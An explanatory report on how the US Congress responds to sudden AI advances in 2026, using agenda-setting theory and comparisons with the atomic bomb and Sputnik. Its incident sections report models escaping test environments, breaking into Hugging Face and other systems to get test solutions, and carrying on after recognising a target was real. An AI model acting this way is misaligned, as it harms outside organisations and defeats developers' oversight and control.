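# How Congress and other legislatures respond to sudden advances in AI

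## What an AI capability shock is, and how Congress makes law

An AI capability shock is a public event that abruptly changes what lawmakers believe AI systems can do, whether or not it harms anyone. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was one. Five more followed in 2026, all involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each raised the question of whether a new law was needed, which falls first to the United States Congress because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind most of these events, are American. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported for CNN in September 2026 (*‘Gambling with our lives’*) that Congress had so far been unwilling to rein in the technology and that the companies more or less policed themselves.

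The definition excludes private briefings, however alarming. Anthropic had been discussing its model Claude Mythos Preview with US officials before it told the public, but the shock came with the announcement. The definition also excludes steady improvement in AI, though over two years that may teach legislators just as much. Because the definition concerns belief, a shock dates from when an event becomes public, not from when it happened. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, but Congress could not react to it until the company disclosed it. Beliefs are hard to observe, so whether a shock has occurred is mostly an inference from what legislators say and write afterwards.

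The closest concept in the policy literature is the "Mythos moment". *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) uses the phrase for sudden AI risks that force a government to improvise. This is somewhat broader than a capability shock because it includes a conflict over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, which would reveal nothing new about what AI can do. The paper also calls Mythos a "warning shot". Strictly, a warning shot is an AI incident that reveals a serious danger while doing limited damage, but Anthropic announced a capability in April, not an incident.

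### Three forms of shock

A developer can demonstrate an ability, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). A system can do something nobody authorised, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its own models had done. Or people who build the technology can warn the public about it, as did the Anthropic researchers quoted in VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

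| Date | Shock | Form | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Demonstrated ability | OpenAI released a chatbot that answered questions in ordinary language. Two months later it had 100 million monthly users. |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Demonstrated ability | Anthropic announced a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. |
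| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | Incident | OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were after the solutions to the test. |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure | Incident | Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. |
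| September 2026 | Warnings by AI company staff | Insider warning | A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company agreed in public. |
| October–November 2026 | Mathematical and cryptographic results | Demonstrated ability | AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several famous open problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also published a new attack on some of the mathematics behind quantum-resistant encryption. |

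Some AI demonstrations are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone could test ChatGPT by typing a question, but a senator could not try Mythos Preview to check Anthropic's statement that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders could still inspect some of the evidence, because Anthropic described flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others had access to Mythos Preview. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, major companies with early access then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical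 US infrastructure, and their warnings are better evidence than the developer's word alone.

The autumn's mathematical results allow the strictest check, since a computer can verify every step of a proof. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. On 26 October the company released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about how hard problems are to compute. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released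 it on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), who maintain the language in which the proof is written, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Anthropic's cryptographic papers of 30 November are closer to what governments usually worry about. Their main result is a much faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems of the kind that quantum-resistant encryption relies on. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the method does not break the US encryption standards, though it expects the attack to improve. It is harder to say how many members of Congress changed their minds about AI because of these papers than because of anything else in the table.

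Incidents provide a different kind of evidence because nobody stages them. In one case, OpenAI was testing the limits of its models' ability to carry out computer attacks, so it had weakened their refusals and left its usual safeguards off. The test environment was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, broke out of it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into Hugging Face to get them. Hugging Face's security team had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it when OpenAI's team made contact. A week after the first disclosure, OpenAI added that the models had also broken into four accounts on other services.

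Lawmakers could learn from this about both the models' abilities and OpenAI's control over them. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee raised both in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, writing that the models had overcome the controls meant to stop them and that OpenAI had seemingly failed to notice in real time. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that policymakers had often treated autonomous computer attacks as a future concern and must now deal with systems that can already carry them out. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, so the call for urgency is unsurprising. But OpenAI agrees on the narrower point about evidence, conceding in its own account that the abilities its tests had measured carry over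 to real systems.

The second disclosure came after OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. In all three incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with Anthropic, so the models had no barrier to break. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time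 it published, and neither had noticed anything.

In July Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend. After a longer investigation, it wrote that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they had been reckless in pursuit of the task. The investigation also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the original search had missed. In a simulated repeat of one incident, the model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Twenty-two House Democrats had already questioned the July assessment in a letter of 10 August, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published. They asked why the models' own written reasoning was strong enough evidence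 to support it. The letter also cites a case in which agents running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

A legislature that acts within two weeks of an incident is therefore relying on a provisional account from the company responsible.

Insider warnings fit the definition least well, because they demonstrate nothing. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (Hajdari, 2026) and posted his reasons on X. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that, unlike in earlier resignations of this kind,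 important staff still at the company endorsed the message. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which CNN misreported as under 10%. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

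The case for listening to these warnings is that the people giving them see models the public has not seen. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to ignore them for that reason, though they admit that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The critics they mention suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the largest firms. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning outright, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Hubinger later clarified, according to Gold and colleagues, that present AI poses little such danger. Hype does not easily explain a resignation, or the open letter that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed in July asking the government for regulation and a slower pace. Still, the claim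 is a forecast about future systems, and a lawmaker who accepts it is mostly trusting the speaker, which the July incidents probably made easier.

### How Congress makes law

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. A bill normally becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Each Congress lasts two years. Bills that have not become law by the end of that period expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

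Congress does most of its work on bills in committees, groups of members responsible for a subject such as commerce or homeland security, and most bills that fail do so there. A committee's chair comes from the party that holds the majority in the chamber and largely decides which bills the committee takes up. A committee can hold hearings, usually public, where members question witnesses, but a hearing doesn't change the law by itself. It can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Members of the minority party can rarely obtain one without help from the majority. The 22 Democrats who wrote to Anthropic in August were in the minority, and their letter was a request rather than a subpoena.

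If a bill survives committee, the majority's leaders can schedule it for the floor, where the whole chamber votes. In the House a simple majority is enough, so the majority party can pass more or less what it likes (Phillips 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. This is called a filibuster, and the senators blocking the bill don't have to keep talking. They can just vote against the motion to end debate (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Nominations and budget measures need only a simple majority.

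The president can veto, or reject, a bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

A president can also act without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. Its authority comes from powers the Constitution or an existing law already gives the president. It cannot provide new funding, and the next president can revoke it. In June 2026, the White House used an executive order to set up a voluntary process through which developers share their models with the government before release, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe.

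### Who controls Congress

ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of a Congress in which Democrats held both chambers, so the response fell to the next one (2023–24), in which Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. In the 2024 election, Republicans "took the Senate and held the House" (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026), and Donald Trump won the presidency. Republicans therefore controlled Congress and the White House throughout the five shocks of 2026. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House, which they had lost four years earlier (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*).

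| Period | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden (Democrat) |
| 2025–26 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump (Republican), from 20 January 2025 |
| From January 2027 | Democratic | Democratic | Donald Trump (Republican) |

Democrats will have large majorities, with at least 258 House seats according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) and 56 Senate seats according to Greene. On a party-line vote, they would be four senators short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 32 Republican representatives. Some Democrats want to weaken or abolish the 60-vote rule, which a simple majority of the Senate could in effect do. But Trump could still veto bills, so Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*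 (2026) suggests that even the most sweeping change to the rule might make no difference until his term ends in 2029.

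## How a sudden event reaches the agenda

In political science, an agenda is the set of problems that people in and around government are paying attention to. The widest agenda includes everything the public thinks government might deal with. A legislature works on far fewer subjects, and only a handful are ever close to a vote. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) points out that space on an agenda is limited, so people work to keep subjects off it as well as to put them on. An AI capability shock can get a committee's attention within days. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of what happens next, and they lead to different expectations.

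### Three accounts of sudden attention

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to believe government should address. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone else is interested. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes in who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and for a short period there is a recognised problem, a ready proposal and the political willingness to act. Someone still has to attach the proposal to the problem, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs.

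An AI shock acts mainly on the problem stream. It doesn't produce a bill or change who chairs a committee. If Kingdon is right, any law that follows a shock will mostly consist of ideas that someone had already written down. The response to the Mythos announcement of 7 April 2026 fits this. Roughly three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced a bill setting out a federal framework for AI. Hardly anyone drafts a national framework in three weeks, so the bill was almost certainly written before the announcement. Kingdon also doubted that a single event achieves much unless it confirms a worry people already have or coincides with similar events.

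Anthony Downs was more pessimistic in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, partly because people become discouraged or bored and partly because another issue is entering its own second stage. In the final stage, which is long, the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs noted, however, that agencies and programmes created during the period of enthusiasm often outlive it.

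For AI, this means that a legislature has a short time to act before the drawbacks of acting become clear, including slower development and a possible loss of ground to China. The years after ChatGPT look much like Downs's third and fourth stages. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but Congress has done little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Downs was thinking of problems that stop being exciting, however, and five AI shocks in about eight months may have restarted the cycle before it could finish.

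Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal at once. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argue that a small group of committees, agencies and companies usually controls a subject, helped by its favourable public image, and that outside criticism tends to fade. But if the image turns bad, new committees take an interest and invite new critics, who attract more attention, so the change reinforces itself. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s it had an image as cheap, clean energy, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Congress abolished that committee in 1977.

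Baumgartner and Jones would expect most AI shocks to change policy very little and an occasional one to change it enormously. The thing to watch is whether new committees take up AI, as some did in 2026. A subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the first known Senate hearing on OpenAI's July incident.

### A threshold model

The same process can produce both long periods of stability and sudden change. Suppose pressure for a new policy builds up from year to year, and policy changes only when the total reaches 10. All the accumulated pressure then turns into policy change, and the total goes back to zero.

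| Year | New pressure | Accumulated pressure | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The largest event, of size 9, comes in year 5. It causes change only because 7 units had already built up, and the same event in year 1 would have changed nothing. By year 5, an event of 3 would also have been enough, though the resulting change would have been 10 rather than 16. One therefore can't judge the importance of a shock from the size of the reaction to it.

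Inputs and outputs both add up to 16 over the five years, so the threshold concentrates change in fewer years without reducing the total. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly figures spread around their average, is about 3.0 for the inputs and 6.4 for the outputs. The outputs include no medium-sized changes, because under this rule a change is either zero or at least 10. Real institutions still make some small changes below the threshold. Agencies adjust their rules and Congress adjusts budgets for inflation, so the zeros become many tiny changes alongside a few huge ones.

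US government budgets usually change little from year to year but occasionally change a lot. In *Policy Punctuations* (1998), Jones, Baumgartner and James True collected the yearly changes in US budget authority (legal permission to spend money) for dozens of spending categories between 1947 and 1995. If budgets responded smoothly to many independent influences, these changes should roughly follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The actual data had far more changes near zero, fewer moderate changes, and more extreme increases and cuts than that curve predicts.

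Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen then compared 15 sets of data, including election results, stock prices and several stages of policymaking, in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003). All 15 showed the pattern to some degree. It was stronger where decisions were harder to make, as they are when many people have to agree. For AI, this suggests that letters and hearings should follow events fairly closely, while statutes should come later and many at a time.

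The threshold model's weakness is that nobody can measure the pressure or the threshold in advance. The model fits budget data, which supports the general idea, but we can't use it to determine whether Congress is now at 7 or at 2. Pressure may also fade over time, as Downs would expect. Suppose that half of the accumulated pressure disappears each year before the new pressure arrives. The yearly totals are then 2, 2, 4, 3 and 10.5, and the last is just enough to move policy in year 5. If the last event had been an 8 instead of a 9, the total would have been 9.5 and policy would not have moved, whereas without fading the total would have been 15. The spacing of events therefore matters. More than three years passed between ChatGPT and Mythos Preview, but only three and a half months between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's disclosure.

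### Birkland's study of disasters

Kingdon treated dramatic events as one influence among several. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) studied them systematically, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals possible harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Because the public finds out about as soon as policymakers do, officials and companies have little time to prepare their account of what happened. OpenAI's July disclosure fits this definition more clearly than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already discussed with US officials. Even in July, though, OpenAI chose the day of the disclosure and wrote the first full account.

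To find out what was on the agenda, Birkland looked at what witnesses told congressional committees. He sorted testimony by its main topic and by whether it concerned a specific event. In his 2005 slides he sets out five influences on how much an event changes the agenda:

- media coverage
- the damage and deaths it causes
- how widely its effects spread
- how many people and groups mobilise to speak about it
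- the attitudes they express towards existing policy.

The summary of Birkland's work in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* linked coverage and damage to greater attention to the problems an event revealed. The politics of each field also made a substantial difference. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

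In congressional testimony on earthquakes, witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who didn't talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to prevent damage. Testimony on hurricanes was mainly about relief in both cases. Birkland attributes much of the difference to expertise. A large professional community of seismologists and engineers kept pressing for prevention between disasters, but the community working on hurricanes was small. Congress created the earthquake programme in 1977 and did not create a comparable one for wind until 2004.

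Some of the earthquake laws on Birkland's list came long after the events that preceded them. California passed a law on safer school buildings in the same year that the 1933 Long Beach earthquake wrecked schools, but the federal act of 1977 followed several events, including an Alaskan earthquake 13 years earlier and one in China in 1975. California also passed laws in 1986 after an earthquake in Mexico City. A distant disaster can therefore influence legislation, provided that someone at home can use it to argue for a law. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, bases its explanation largely on experience accumulated from earlier events, which is close to the threshold model.

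### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the highly visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanup legislation. Television showed oiled birds and blackened beaches for weeks, and it was clear whose oil it was. Environmental groups mobilised heavily. Birkland records competing stories about the cause, which blamed an act of God, a drunk captain or government interference, but the damage was undeniable. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without a dissenting vote on the final text.

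Congress had also accumulated 14 years' worth of bills during the deadlock. Much of the disagreement had been over preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The spill added no new ideas about preemption, but it made continued delay hard to defend, which is the kind of change to look for under Kingdon's account.

Congress passed nothing on the scale of the Oil Pollution Act after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Regulators did tighten their rules on training and emergency planning. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Birkland links the less concrete results to the intangible effects of the accident and to a political arena that was already highly polarised. Neither side had to change its mind, because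 opponents of nuclear power could describe the accident as a narrow escape from catastrophe and supporters could say that the safety systems had kept people from harm.

Most AI shocks so far look more like Three Mile Island. The July incidents caused no known injuries, and the clearest victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company. Anthropic first described its own incidents as mostly an operational failure, which was also a causal story, and it was disputed. On this reading, AI events without visible victims will cause a lot of concern but lead to comparatively little legislation.

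But the two cases in this comparison differ in two ways at once. If polarisation was the main obstacle in 1979, the prospects for AI are better, because both parties demanded answers in 2026. The earthquake record also suggests that a persistent group of experts can partly make up for a lack of recent victims, and AI safety researchers now testify regularly in Congress. Lawmakers may not need real victims if they can picture them. In April 2026 some House members attended a closed briefing on AI models whose safeguards users had bypassed, and saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Rep. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" afterwards, Axios reported. The briefing was not a capability shock, but the harm was easy to imagine, unlike the harm from a flaw in an operating system.

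*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes testimony about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment, then guessed at thousands of passwords in quick succession. None of them worked, because the utility no longer used the default ones. If the attack had succeeded, people might have lost their water supply, and the event would have had some of the visibility of an oil spill.

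### How much attention Congress pays to AI

Problems can also reach the agenda without a dramatic event, when a regular statistic gets worse. No reliable statistic exists for accidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Sen. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the September hearing that policymakers don't know the full scale of the problem, because companies may never report many incidents. Congress therefore depends heavily on the events that become public.

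Measures of congressional attention are better, though still rough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, the latest full year counted. The sevenfold increase from 2022 to 2023 came right after the release of ChatGPT. Committees usually meet less in election years such as 2022, which may explain some of the increase but can't explain most of it.

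The count for 2025 was 22% below the count for 2023 but still more than five times the count for 2022. This roughly fits Downs's claim that problems that have been through the cycle keep a higher average level of attention than those that haven't. Attention to AI had also been growing before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) found that mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and that of 2019–20.

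The mix of witnesses has also changed. Industry supplied 13% of witnesses in 2017–18 and 37% in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10% and the share from universities from 26% to 15%. Between 2017 and 2025, the most common subjects were general AI governance, with 113 witnesses, and national security, with 74. The House heard 36 witnesses on AI in finance and economic policy, and the Senate heard three. Other subjects included health, education, energy and transport, so no single committee is responsible for AI. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, this makes it hard for one friendly committee to keep control of the subject, though it may also make it hard for any committee to finish a bill.

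A witness count does not show how many hearings the witnesses were spread across, or whether they praised AI or wanted to restrict it. The count also stops before 2026, when most of the shocks took place.

### How quickly Congress responded

The table gives the number of days from each shock to the first known response of each type. Nearly all the figures are upper limits, because committees don't announce every closed briefing and an earlier hearing or bill may have touched on the same event.

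| Shock | First briefing | First hearing | First bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 195 | 98 | 147 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 16 | 58 | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | 56 | 71 | 51 (announced) |
| Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July 2026 | 47 | 62 | 42 (announced) |
| Insider warnings, from 8 September 2026 | Not established | 22 | 2 (announced) |
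| Mathematical and cryptographic results, from 6 October 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

After ChatGPT's release, a House subcommittee held a hearing on advances in AI on 8 March 2023. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a bill on 26 April to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, and the Senate held a briefing for all its members on 13 June. A new Congress had begun in January and needed some weeks to set up its committees, so the slow start is weak evidence of how seriously members took the technology.

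Members raised Mythos Preview before the first briefing in the table. On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a conversation that covered fake pornography, the war with Iran and the energy use of data centres. Many of the lawmakers also worried openly about Mythos. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The subcommittee had probably planned the meeting before the announcement, which suggests that a shock gains attention fastest when a suitable meeting is already scheduled.

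OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on 23 April. The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models on 4 June (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, had said in April that Congress was "light years behind" AI.

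Ogles and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, sent OpenAI a letter about the July incident dated 31 July, ten days after the disclosure (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They announced it on 3 August (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed two letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The resulting Senate hearing is dated 30 September (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026).

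A letter took ten days and a hearing took 71. Congress's summer recess accounts for much of the difference, but the work of Jones, Sulkin and Larsen would also lead one to expect a hearing to take longer. Two members can write a letter whenever they like, whereas a hearing requires a chair, a date and willing witnesses.

The responses in September were faster. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI's incident. The same day, Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Both senators cited the Hugging Face attack, and ABC News judged that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to Coxon. That week, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced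 development until a regulator had set safety rules. Members had also just returned from recess, and Sanders and Casar may have planned their announcement before Coxon resigned, so the 2-day figure in the table doesn't establish that his resignation caused the responses.

There is no apparent response to the proofs of October and November 2026 comparable to the July letters, though the evidence is thin. The best indication comes from the House Science Committee, whose work is closer to mathematics than that of most committees. On 25 November, 50 days after OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the committee Republicans' page *Artificial Intelligence* listed nothing on AI newer than a 15 September statement by the chair, Brian Babin, which followed a briefing on an "AI Agent Cyber Incident". But this is one party's page for one committee, and many members spent October campaigning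 for the midterm elections. The lack of a hearing would also prove little, because the hearings after Mythos Preview and OpenAI's disclosure came 58 and 71 days later, and in early December the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was only about two weeks old.

If the silence is real, Kingdon's distinction between a condition and a problem helps explain it. A problem is a condition that people think somebody should do something about. A proved theorem damages nobody's property, and no group of constituents is asking Congress to respond to it. A legislator would have to infer from the proof what the same system might do elsewhere, and few have the training to do that without help. Anthropic's cryptographic papers fit the definition of a focusing event much better because they point to possible harm.

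## What Congress did after earlier technological shocks and crises

A committee can hold a hearing on a new AI model within two months of its announcement, but the shocks of 2026 are too recent for us to know how often such attention leads to a law. We do know how Congress responded to the atomic bomb, the Soviet satellite Sputnik, gene splicing and the cloning of a sheep, each of which abruptly changed what members believed was technically possible. Congress passed major laws after the bomb and Sputnik, but none on gene splicing or human cloning. The attacks of September 2001, the financial collapse of 2008 and the SolarWinds computer breach of 2020 are useful comparisons because they show how quickly and how slowly Congress can act in a crisis.

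### The atomic bomb

Hardly anyone in Congress knew that the atomic bomb project existed before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Executive agencies had hidden its funding in their budgets, and the chairmen of four committees had passed the requests along on behalf of the rest of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which includes a history of how Congress oversaw atomic energy.

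Before the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department's advisory group on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already discussed the department's draft bill, written by two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. At the administration's request, Rep. Andrew May and Sen. Edwin Johnson introduced a version on 3 October, 58 days after the bombing. The May-Johnson bill would have put a commission in charge of all sources of atomic energy and the research into them, and given the president little power to remove its members.

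The War Department expected the bill to pass quickly because it worked smoothly with the military affairs committees of both chambers. The House committee approved the bill in November. In the Senate, several members objected to sending it to the military affairs committee because that would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, used a procedural manoeuvre to delay it. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb also campaigned against the bill. They disliked continued military control of research and the penalties for security breaches, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how these scientists became political activists. But their colleagues Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer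 found the bill acceptable.

President Truman's objection was more self-interested. The White House decided that the bill took too much authority from the president, and Truman privately withdrew his support shortly after the House committee approved it.

This left room for Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, who had introduced a rudimentary, little-noticed bill a month after Hiroshima. In October he persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, and became its chair. After several weeks of hearings, he introduced a new bill on 20 December that proposed a full-time civilian commission whose members the president could dismiss. According to Atomic Archive, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the bill provided too little security and gave the military too small a role. In a letter to McMahon, Truman (1946) asked for a law "with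 utmost speed", but Congress took another six months. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House followed on 20 July, after supporters of the May-Johnson approach failed to send it back to the military affairs committee. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Act was a delegation, a law that gives the president or an agency power to decide later. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the government's monopoly on atomic research, and the president could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that Congress did not regulate the use of the weapons at all. Congress acknowledged in the first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) that the social and economic effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". Rep. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut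 Republican, told the House that many members were torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without them.

Congress kept an unusual amount of control in this case. The act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and sole responsibility for all bills on the subject, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The joint committee had about 20 staff at a time when most committees could employ only ten. From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and then wait 30 days, which gave Congress a chance to block them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the committee was fairly passive in its first years and used its power more fully later.

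The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also became enthusiastic about the technology it oversaw. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the following year. Congress couldn't fully copy the committee for AI, because much of the committee's leverage came from a kind of veto over executive decisions that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

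### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite did little except transmit a radio signal, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. The public was much more alarmed than President Eisenhower, who played the launch down. The Soviets had also put a dog into orbit by the time Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings 52 days after Sputnik's launch. In December, an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras.

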